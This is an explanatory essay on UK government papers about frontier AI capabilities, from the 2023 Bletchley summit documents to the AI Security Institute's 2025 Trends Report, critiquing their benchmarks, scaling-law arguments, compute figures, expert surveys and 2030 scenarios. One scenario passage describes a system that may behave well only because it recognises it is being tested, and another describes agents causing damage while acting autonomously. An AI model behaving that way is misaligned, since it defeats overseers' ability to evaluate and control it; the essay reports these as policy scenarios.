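# UK government papers on frontier AI capabilities, from the 2023 Bletchley summit to the AI Security Institute's trend reporting

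## The papers, their authors and their purpose

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) is a discussion paper on what the most advanced AI systems of the day could do and the dangers they posed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it, with two annexes, a week before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The AI Security Institute, a testing body inside DSIT, published a different kind of successor, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025.

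Officials based the 2023 papers mostly on other people's evidence: published test scores, research papers, conversations with experts and intelligence assessments. The Trends Report draws mainly on the government's own tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years. The two are hard to compare directly because scores from 2023 and 2025 seldom measure the same thing.

### Why a summit needed a capability paper

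The UK government announced five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023. The first was a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and of the need to act. The others concerned international collaboration, the safety measures that individual organisations should take, joint research (including research on how to evaluate what models can do) and a showcase of AI used for good. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, the government conceded that the capabilities of future models were very hard to predict, sometimes even for the people building them.

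About 150 people attended the summit, including ministers, company executives, academics and representatives of civil society, and they arrived with different understandings of the technology. The UK government's closing statement, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), described the problem as a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" and called the discussion paper an initial step towards a shared understanding.

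The paper had a political job too. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave a speech on AI on 26 October, and the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a press release of the same day, presented the papers and the speech together. (It gives 26 October as the day of publication; the documents themselves carry the date of 25 October.)

UK government officials wrote *Frontier AI* to explain why they believed AI risk needed more research, as the introduction makes clear. They concentrated on evidence for risks, though they noted that some experts think such risks are overstated and included a section on the systems' limitations. They asked readers to treat the paper as the start of a conversation. This focus does not make the evidence wrong, but officials only partly set out to assess how capable AI was overall in 2023.

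The discussion paper covers a wider range of risks than the summit did. The summit's organisers concentrated on misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack with AI help, and loss of control, where advanced systems stop acting in line with human intentions. They thought existing international and national processes could better handle misinformation, bias and mass automation. The paper, however, includes a chapter on societal harms that covers the information environment, the labour market and bias.

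### What counts as frontier AI

The government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The annexes use the same wording with small changes.

Half of this definition is relative, because a frontier model has to match the best models of its day rather than reach a fixed test score, size or amount of computing power. In October 2023 that meant chiefly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text by predicting the next word. The paper's examples were the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. By the end of 2025 the same definition covered a different generation of systems. A relative definition keeps the label current, but it also means that a chart of the frontier's progress can level off but hardly fall, because if a new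 model does worse than an old one, the old one remains the frontier.

Officials did not always apply the definition consistently. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) lists abilities, including better memory, planning and accuracy, that future systems would need in order to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". Read literally, this makes no sense, because the most advanced models of the day meet the definition whatever their faults. The writers seem to have had in mind a second, more demanding definition that only a truly general system would meet.

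The word "general-purpose" excludes narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task or a small group of tasks well. The discussion paper names three powerful systems that it leaves out for this reason: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The summit's scope was different. It included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded low-risk narrow systems and general models that had fallen behind the frontier.

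The discussion paper still covers some of the excluded systems. Its section on biological weapons includes AlphaFold2 and a protein-design tool called RFDiffusion, because a language model can operate such tools for people who could not otherwise use them. The paper also uses image generators to illustrate how fast AI had improved. For the Trends Report, AISI (the AI Security Institute) focused more closely on language models. It tested frontier models released between 2022 and October 2025, and added freely downloadable ones where they helped to show how capabilities spread.

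### Five documents

The discussion paper and its two original annexes came out together. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A. GO-Science staff did desk research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The annex includes five short scenarios for AI in 2030.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* names no author. Its sources include intelligence assessments as well as research, expert views and open material. Its subject is generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images or sound, whether or not they are at the frontier. It excludes military uses and covers only the period to 2025.

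Annex C, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), is the full version of the scenarios, which GO-Science developed quickly in 2023 to feed into the summit. The report's cover is dated January 2024, but it appeared on the discussion paper's web page only on 28 April 2025, so the public could not read it in full until eighteen months after the other 2023 papers. By then the UK had changed government, and parts of the report may have become dated, as GO-Science had warned they soon might.

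| Document | Published | Author | Evidence | Intended reader | Official status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | 25 October 2023 | DSIT (publisher; no named authors) | Published research and test results | Summit participants | Not government policy |
| Annex A | 25 October 2023 | GO-Science | Desk research, over 50 experts | Policymakers | "Not a statement of government policy" |
| Annex B | October 2023 | No named author | Research, expert views, intelligence assessments | Summit participants | Annex to the discussion paper; no separate disclaimer |
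| Annex C | 28 April 2025 (cover: January 2024) | GO-Science | Research, over 70 experts, a small public engagement exercise | Government departments and AI policy experts | Scenarios, not predictions; assumes no new UK policy |
| Trends Report | 18 December 2025 | AISI | Mainly AISI's own tests | Governments, industry, the public | No policy recommendations; not a forecast |

The disclaimers in the last column allowed ministers to present the discussion paper to other governments without committing themselves to anything in it. The outside experts who reviewed the paper only commented on drafts, so being named does not mean they endorsed it. As a result, nobody in particular is responsible for the paper's claims, even though it is an official publication.

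The Trends Report is easier to attribute. The AI Security Institute's PDF names dozens of contributors, and most of the results are the institute's own. According to the UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report covers what systems can do in controlled tests and offers neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world AI risks today. The report makes no recommendations, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government will use the findings to inform policy decisions and guide its work with AI developers.

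### The institute behind the Trends Report

In 2023 the government could hardly have written a report based on its own tests. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, of May 2024, the institute's chair recalls that DSIT had only one AI researcher when he arrived in Whitehall in June 2023. Eleven months later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The launch went together with an agreement on testing. Participating countries undertook to develop state-led evaluation of AI models, and participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next ones. The summit also commissioned a separate international report on the state of the science, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report took over the job of reviewing the literature, which the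 discussion paper had attempted in a hurry, and AISI could concentrate on measurement. (It ran the secretariat for Bengio's report as well.)

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". At Bletchley the government had promised a broad remit, from social harms, including bias and misinformation, to loss of control. The Trends Report has a chapter on societal impacts, which covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and AI in critical infrastructure, but it has no section on bias.

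The government had also said at Bletchley that it would seek to make the institute's work widely available. For two years this happened only in part. AISI published its first set of results, from tests of publicly available models, in May 2024, and later published some pre-release evaluations of individual models. But it stated in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a post that accompanied the report, that it had so far shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report was its first public account of how results had changed over time. AISI withheld the details of high-risk tests from the report to prevent misuse, and did not identify the model or company behind each score.

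AISI said that it aimed to publish regular editions of the report, and the government's press release already called it a regular publication. Ten months later there was still only one edition. The list of posts on AISI's website runs to late October 2026 without a second, and the site's banner still links to the first. AISI has instead published a series of separate results, most of which do name the models. In May 2026, for example, it published a new estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing, and in July a comparison of leading downloadable models with closed ones. The Government Office for Science replaced its earlier scenarios in June with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), made with AISI and DSIT. The December 2025 edition remains the latest official report to cover all the fields that AISI tests, and it includes no model released after October 2025.

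### Terms for measuring AI

Both sets of papers use a few technical terms, and one imaginary test can explain most of them. If someone wrote 100 chemistry questions with an answer key and gave them to every new AI model, that test would be a **benchmark**, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

If the best models all score 98 or 99 after two years, the benchmark has reached **saturation**. Its scores no longer distinguish the best systems from one another, so a flat line on the chart doesn't show whether AI has stopped improving at chemistry.

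A high score can also mislead if someone has posted the test questions and answers online and the text has ended up in a model's training data. This is called **contamination**, and the model may then recall answers that it could not have worked out. The discussion paper cites evidence that language models do less well when someone rewords a question so that it differs from text in their training data. One would expect this if the models relied partly on memory, though it does not prove that any particular benchmark is contaminated.

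A **human baseline** is the score that a stated group of people got on the same tasks as a model, and the model's score is hard to interpret without one. On AISI's own chemistry questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48%, so a model that scored 50% would be about level with them, even though 50% is a poor mark in most exams. The baseline also depends on who is tested, and first-year students would have scored lower.

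An **agent** is an AI system that carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. If told to compare the boiling points of ten compounds, it might search the web, copy the figures into a file, search again for any that are missing and draw a chart. A language model by itself only produces text, so to act as an agent it needs a **scaffold**, which is software around the model that gives it tools or memory or splits the job into steps.

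The discussion paper's example is AutoGPT, a program that prompted the model GPT-4 to break a large task into smaller ones, hand these to copies of itself, save notes and browse the internet. Agents of that time often got stuck in loops. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold (the software built around it), so a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model.

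## Published benchmarks, exam scores and scaling curves in the 2023 papers

Officials took the scores and charts in the 2023 papers from companies, academics and groups that collect data on AI trends, chiefly the research group Epoch, and did not test any AI systems themselves. The papers usually cite a source without describing how the test worked, so readers have to check the source to judge a number.

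### Lists and sample answers

The UK government's discussion paper begins its case for rapid progress with Epoch's list of eight notable achievements between April 2022 and August 2023. In three of them, an AI system did well on a test designed for people. One system was estimated to rank above the median in programming competitions, another beat the median on several American admissions exams, and another passed the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A fourth, the discovery of new algorithms for multiplying matrices, is a mathematical result that anyone can check. The other four are demonstrations: making realistic pictures from text, explaining unfamiliar jokes, summarising whole books and analysing data.

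A list like this can show that something is possible but not how often it works, because it leaves out failures and the demonstrations have no scores. Four of the eight entries cite OpenAI or Anthropic on their own products, and two more cite researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. The matrix system, like the picture generators, is narrow AI and so falls outside the paper's scope.

The paper then compares how three generations of OpenAI's models answered when asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they stay up. GPT-2 (2019) produced something like a forum post asking for comments. GPT-3 (2020) put the laptop at the bottom, then the book, the eggs and the bottle, in a stack that would probably fall. GPT-4 (2023) laid the book flat and arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, with space between them.

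The improvement is striking, but the comparison rests on one question, with one answer from each model and no marking scheme, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI also had not trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, so it only continued the text it received, and part of the difference comes from this rather than from knowledge about eggs. In the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science staff concluded from questions of this kind only that models showed "some capabilities" in reasoning about physical objects.

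### Exams and school mathematics

GPT-4's exam results came from its developer, OpenAI, which reported above-median scores on the GRE (for American postgraduate courses), the LSAT (for law schools) and the mathematics part of the SAT (for universities). Officials also wrote that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4, released months later, scored "around the median human level". They cite no source for this comparison, which makes sense only if the humans are students who sat a calculus exam, since most people have never studied calculus.

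Annex A includes two mathematics results for GPT-4, which at its launch reportedly ranked in the top 11% on the SAT's mathematics test but in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, an American competition for pupils of about 16 and under. Both tests cover school mathematics, but the SAT mostly rewards standard methods, while AMC 10 problems are more complex and often need an idea that pupils haven't practised in class.

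Part of the gap arises because OpenAI compared GPT-4 with a different group of pupils on each test. Pupils of all abilities sit the SAT because universities ask for it, but the AMC 10 attracts pupils who like mathematics enough to enter a competition, so any given rank is harder to reach on the AMC 10. Even so, the two results fit what GO-Science staff wrote about mathematics in general, that models could solve some complex problems and still fail very simple ones.

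They also reported scores above 85% on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, for Claude 2, PaLM 2 and "GPT-all" (presumably a slip for GPT-4). The scores came from a public leaderboard and Anthropic's own page about Claude 2.

Annex A wrongly describes GSM8K as problems for children aged 4 to 10. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the benchmark in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem. American middle school pupils are roughly 11 to 14. GO-Science staff may have worked from the phrase "grade school", which usually means primary school. The error makes the models look worse than they were, because 85% is a more respectable score on problems that can stretch a 12-year-old than on sums for small children.

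The benchmark has about 8,500 problems, of which Cobbe and colleagues set aside 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the main difficulty is working out which sums to do. In one example, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. The solver has to work out how many sodas are left.

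In one problem, guests have 9, 8 and 5 of the 36 drinks, so 14 remain. The paper gives the answer as 11 because its solution adds an extra 3. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors, but this is one of only three they printed. A model that answers such a problem correctly is marked wrong. These errors hardly matter when models score 85%, but they make a difference between 98% and 99% almost meaningless.

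### What a scaling law predicts

Officials relied mainly on scaling laws to argue that progress would continue, because a list of successes was not enough. A language model predicts the next word of a text by giving every possible word a probability, and developers measure its error by the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is near zero when the model gave the correct word a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Developers average the error over a huge amount of text.

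A scaling law is a formula that relates this average error to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. If the first tenfold increase cuts the error by 10%, from 3.0 to 2.7, the next cuts it to 2.43 and the one after that to about 2.19. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the error by slightly less. A developer can train a few small models, fit the formula to their errors and predict the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

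The discussion paper includes a graph of this relationship from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. Officials noted that the trend had held over many orders of magnitude, but acknowledged that people care little about next-word prediction for its own sake. To connect it to useful abilities, they added a graph from a 2023 study by Owen, in which average scores on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, rise with training compute.

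BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. The tasks include three-digit addition, unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. MMLU has questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. An average over so many tasks tends to rise smoothly even if scores on the individual tasks do not. If models mastered each of 200 tasks abruptly, but each at a different model size, the average would climb in 200 small steps. On a graph, these would look like a steady slope, which wouldn't show which task models would master next.

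A model's average error in predicting words can fall for a long time while its arithmetic barely improves, because answers to addition problems make up a tiny share of the text it learns from. Officials acknowledged that average performance improves fairly predictably but that improvements on specific real-world problems are much harder to foresee.

The discussion paper uses MMLU as an example of predictable improvement, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists it among abilities that appear abruptly. The models in the 2022 paper did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² operations or fewer, and far better with 30 to 50 times as many. A plot of only the models above that threshold may well show a steady climb.

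The history of GSM8K is a reason to be wary of extending such lines. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on its problems and extrapolated the scores. They estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of the test, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had, though they called this extrapolation naive. Two years later three models had scored above 85%.

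*TinyGSM* (2023) reports how well very small models could do on GSM8K. Its researchers had GPT-3.5 write a large set of problems in the same style, with solutions as short computer programs. Training on these raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a second small model, a verifier that picks the most promising of several attempted answers, raised the score above 80%.

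The 2021 line failed because it assumed that methods would stay the same. Cobbe and colleagues had drawn it to argue for better methods, and found that their verifier improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The *TinyGSM* result also means that a high score on GSM8K may reflect extensive training on similar questions, which makes it weaker evidence of general mathematical ability.

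### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

Officials warned that some abilities might appear unexpectedly, and reprinted graphs from Wei and colleagues to illustrate this. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a typical graph, the score stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply.

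GPT-3 models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with two- and three-digit numbers. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many operations to do better than that. In another test, Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design, so the obstacle seems to have been scale.

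Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a problem takes ten steps and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right, its chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
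|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Researchers who count correct steps see the gradual improvement shown in the middle column, but those who give marks only for a perfect answer see almost no success until accuracy per step reaches about 70%. The success rate then rises quickly, from about 11% at 80% accuracy per step to 60% at 95%. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will most likely score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

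Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real models do not make their mistakes independently, so they checked the idea on GPT-3 models, which they had multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scores showed the usual jump when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many digits were wrong in the same answers. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance.

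Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, where more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One is exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. The other is a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. Under that rule, a model can assign steadily more probability to the correct option and still score nothing until that option becomes the most likely. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with a rule that takes account of the probabilities, its jumps disappeared too. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave their paper an Outstanding Paper award.

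Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because it did not let them predict the size at which scores would rise sharply, and because some jumps occurred on tasks where partial credit makes no sense.

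Later work has not settled whether scoring methods explain these abrupt gains. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their average prediction error instead of their size. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply only once this error fell below a threshold, under both continuous and discontinuous scoring rules. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures, which are hard to attribute to harsh scoring.

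Annex A mentions a different objection, that the abilities may not be new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts Lu and colleagues' argument that they result from what a model has memorised, its knowledge of language and its capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On this view, a larger model looks as if it has acquired dozens of separate skills because it is better at using such examples.

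In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the debate over whether abilities appear suddenly and concluded that smoother scoring removes some of the jumps but not others. They thought both sides had relied too much on the shape of benchmark curves, and that an identifiable mechanism inside the model that accounts for the ability would be more convincing evidence. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in only a handful of the 137 cases that Wei and colleagues catalogued. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

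The dispute matters less to a government than it may seem. The rise from 11% to 60% is real for someone who needs all ten steps to come out right, whether to write a working program or to carry out an attack, even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues offered some hope of predicting such a rise, but only for a tester who measures the steps separately and knows how many the task requires.

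Officials handled this well in the discussion paper, citing both sides and concluding that, whichever was right, nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. GO-Science staff were less careful in Annex A. Their example of emergence was arithmetic, one of the cases most open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. They also wrote that detailed prediction will be difficult as long as many experts interpret new abilities as emergent. But the difficulty depends on how models behave, and experts could be wrong about that.

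### The compute figures

Much of the argument that progress would continue depends on the growth of compute, but the discussion paper's figures for that growth are not quite consistent. Officials wrote that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million over the past decade, which is about 5.9-fold a year, or a doubling every four to five months.

A footnote attributes the growth to spending on compute, which had roughly tripled each year, and to the price of compute, which had fallen by about 30% a year. Together, those rates give developers about 4.3 times as much compute each year (3 ÷ 0.7). Over ten years that compounds to a factor of about 2 million, roughly one twenty-sixth of the figure in the text. The tripling is also hard to reconcile with the statement that the cost of training runs had risen from a few pounds to many millions. Ten years of tripling multiplies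 spending by about 59,000, which turns £5 into roughly £300,000.

Both sets of numbers may be defensible. The factor of 55 million compares two end points, so it is much larger if the first system used unusually little compute, whereas analysts usually estimate annual rates by fitting a line through many models. The choice of rate matters when extending the trend, because five years at 5.9-fold a year gives about five times as much compute as five years at 4.3-fold.

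In another footnote, officials projected that the cost of a single training run would reach $150 billion. They started from a reported compute cost of $50 million for GPT-4 and assumed that spending would keep tripling every year for seven years. Tripling $50 million seven times gives about $109 billion. Rounding may explain the difference, since growth of 3.14 times a year would give $150 billion.

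The assumptions affect the result far more than the slip does. Elsewhere in the paper, officials cite the head of OpenAI as saying that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, though that may include more than compute. Starting from $100 million doubles the result to $219 billion. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year from $50 million, the result would be about $31 billion. Officials used the projection to argue that the recent pace could not last far beyond 2030 without new approaches, and a cost of $109 billion supports that argument about as well as $150 billion does. But the main text gives the cost as "hundreds of billions of pounds", which is more than either figure.

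According to the discussion paper, better algorithms had also roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year, and training data was growing by more than 50% a year. Combined with the lower estimate of compute growth, the algorithmic gain was equivalent to a nearly ninefold increase in compute each year. However, the halving estimate for language models came from an analysis that Epoch had not yet published, so readers in October 2023 could not check it.

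### What could distort the scores

In Annex A, GO-Science staff gave the most direct warnings about test scores. They wrote that developers' checks may fail to detect contamination, and that the most extensive evaluations tended to come from the models' own developers, with limited peer review. Elsewhere in the annex, they wrote that these companies benefit from seeming powerful because it attracts investment.

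These warnings are relevant to the mathematics results, because GPT-4's exam rankings came from OpenAI and Anthropic's page was one of the two sources for GSM8K. But the passage on contamination comes ten paragraphs before those scores, in a section about reasoning, and the paper doesn't link the two. A reader who turns straight to the mathematics section learns that models make mistakes, but not that the scores might be too high.

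How testers phrase a question also changes the result. The discussion paper noted that asking a model to think "step by step" significantly improves its performance on mathematics and logic. Cobbe and colleagues had measured a related effect in training. A model trained to write out its working solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 5.2% for one trained to give only the final answer. GO-Science reported that language models got worse at planning when the key variables had random names, and suggested that the models might be matching patterns from their training data.

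In the discussion paper, officials worried more that tests might miss things a model can do than that they might overstate its abilities. They listed ways to get more out of an existing model: better prompts, tools such as web browsers, better scaffolds, further training on high-quality data, and several systems working together. These cost little compared with building a new model, so a score at launch may understate what users can do with the same model a year later.

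The reasoning is sound, but one citation is odd. Officials wrote that researchers and users often uncover surprising capabilities that testing before release had missed, and they cited *The Reversal Curse* as an example. But that study describes a failure, in which models that learn that A is B often can't work out that B is A. Officials also cited it, more fittingly, in their list of limitations.

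Contamination makes a score too high, and weak prompting or missing tools make it too low. Neither paper estimates the size of either error, so a reader can't tell whether the 85% score on GSM8K overstates or understates the models' ability.

### Where the tests stand now

GSM8K and MMLU have since become saturated, and errors in GSM8K's answer key limit what the last few points on that test could mean. The current version of the survey by Berti and colleagues cites scores on GSM8K and three harder tests: GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; ARC-AGI, which has visual puzzles; and AIME, the competition for which the best AMC entrants qualify. Researchers have thus moved on from the AMC, in which GPT-4 reportedly finished in the bottom fifth, to the next round. Berti and colleagues warn that the scores they cite on all four tests will date quickly.

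## Expert judgement, intelligence assessments and scenarios

Officials relied on judgement to assess when AI might match people at most kinds of work, who would misuse it, and whether its developers could keep it under control, because ministers could not learn these things from 2023 test scores. They consulted experts, cited surveys of researchers, wrote scenarios and borrowed the probability scale that intelligence analysts use.

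### The experts and the reviewers

GO-Science staff spent six months reading research and talking to experts. The UK government's Annex A names 50 people, most of them academics, who gave advice, joined workshops or commented on drafts. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one each at Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials from 18 public bodies, including the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, also contributed. The work was hurried, and staff thanked the experts for coping with unreasonable deadlines. Many of the annex's 189 references are preprints, papers posted before formal peer review.

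Staff attributed most opinions to "some experts" or "many experts", without names or numbers. Readers therefore can't tell how many people held a view, or whether those people worked for a university or for a company with a commercial interest.

DSIT had a separate panel of eight reviewers for the discussion paper, named by the UK government as Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Arvind Narayanan, Irene Solaiman and John McDermid, who also advised on Annex A. Bengio and Christiano had warned that people might lose control of advanced AI, while Narayanan was known as a critic of exaggerated claims about it. A panel this mixed was unlikely to agree on a forecast. Officials usually described both sides of a dispute without choosing between them, and they did not record what any reviewer had objected to.

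### Dates for artificial general intelligence

GO-Science staff defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Experts' estimates of when it would first arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts did not think it was possible at all. In a note to Annex A, staff explained that they had not surveyed a representative sample and gave the range only to show how uncertain experts were.

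Part of the spread may come from how experts defined AGI. Staff noted that the definitions differed, so someone with a loose one could say 2030 and someone with a strict one 2070, even if both expected the same machines in 2030. But the experts also disagreed about how AI would improve. Some expected existing designs to be enough, given more compute, data and money. Others thought this approach would reach its limits, and that progress would then depend on new designs and better hardware.

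Staff warned that many of the people predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and judged it highly likely that such incentives influenced what industry figures said, both in private and in public. But staff also acknowledged that developers may have a better idea of what their next models will do, whereas independent experts generally could not examine how the systems worked inside. Ignoring the companies' forecasts therefore means losing information along with the bias, and staff suggested no way to separate the two.

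They concluded that focusing on AGI might not be productive, because a system that far exceeds people at some tasks and lags behind them at others can still be dangerous. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science similarly advised policymakers not to fixate on a threshold that nobody has defined precisely.

### Three surveys of researchers

The discussion paper cites a more precise-looking estimate: in some surveys of published machine-learning researchers, the median respondent predicted a "greater than 10% chance" of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. The paper adds that critics had challenged these surveys, but leaves the details to a footnote.

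According to that footnote in the UK government's paper, the survey Grace and colleagues published in 2018 had 406 respondents, the one Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 had 296, and the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts had 734. Response rates were about 20% for the first two surveys and 17% for the third.

These response rates limit what the surveys can show. If 734 people were 17% of those invited, AI Impacts approached about 4,300 researchers and some 3,600 did not reply. A median above 10% means that at least half of the respondents gave a figure above 10%. Half of 17% is 8.5%, so the answers alone show only that about one in twelve of the researchers invited gave such a figure. Any broader conclusion depends on assuming that the researchers who did not reply thought much like those who did.

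The assumption that respondents resemble non-respondents may be roughly right. Grace's and Zhang's teams both compared the two groups and found no significant bias. But officials pointed out that the groups might differ in ways nobody had measured. For example, researchers who expect human-level AI soon may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it.

A researcher who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10% or 15% still thinks it will probably not arrive by then. Officials therefore did not contradict themselves when they wrote that many, and perhaps most, other researchers did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years. In Annex A, GO-Science staff reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

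Even a survey with a perfect response rate would only measure opinion. It could show that a profession takes an idea seriously or, if repeated with the same wording, that its views have shifted. GO-Science staff noted that past surveys had used different questions and definitions, which makes such comparisons hard. Expertise in building AI also does not make someone good at forecasting it. Officials wrote in the discussion paper that recent progress had surprised machine-learning researchers, but that people had also often predicted breakthroughs that never came. All three surveys date from before the release of GPT-4.

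### Five versions of 2030

GO-Science staff wrote five scenarios rather than try to choose among the experts' forecasts. They used a method that combines workshops with general morphological analysis, a systematic way of checking which outcomes could plausibly occur together. More than 30 experts from industry and academia contributed.

The Government Office for Science later described the steps. Staff picked five factors that were important and uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They described two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 possible combinations. They then tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

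The Government Office for Science's full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor. The table gives the capability scores.

| Scenario | Capability score | The most advanced AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Open-source agents plan and complete complex tasks by themselves, sometimes causing damage along the way |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | One company's system can do almost any cognitive task and may be able to improve itself |
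| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Fairly narrow but capable systems automate work in fields such as IT, accounting and transport |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Many moderately capable systems make text, voices and video that are hard to tell from human work |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Systems write better than in 2023 but still make factual errors and struggle with tasks that have many steps |

Two scenarios share the top score but describe different problems. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, anyone can obtain powerful AI agents, and intelligence services find terrorist groups using them to try to develop biological weapons. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a single company controls the leading system, and testers can't tell whether it behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. The two scenarios call for different policies, but a forecast of capability alone would not have distinguished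 them.

GO-Science stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. The experts voted for variety rather than likelihood, so the choice of five does not show which futures they most expected. Staff also assumed that the UK government would introduce no new policies before 2030. They called this implausible, but assumed it so that departments could add a policy to each scenario and see how it performed. They left out mostly positive futures because most of the experts agreed that governments would have to act to contain the risks. Even so, staff did not regard the harms in the scenarios as inevitable.

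By June 2026, AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario with the least capable AI, was no longer plausible. In that scenario, AI still struggles with complex reasoning in 2030 and usually needs close human supervision. But the Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that AI systems already worked with high autonomy and outperformed experts in certain fields. In the slowest of its new scenarios, AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030.

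### Annex B and its probability words

Annex B resembles an intelligence report more than a research paper. It gives no references, so a reader can't tell which statements rest on intelligence assessments and which on published research or expert opinion. The UK government published data for only two of the annex's charts. One shows that companies working alone built 20 of the 21 notable AI systems of 2022, and that universities working alone built none.

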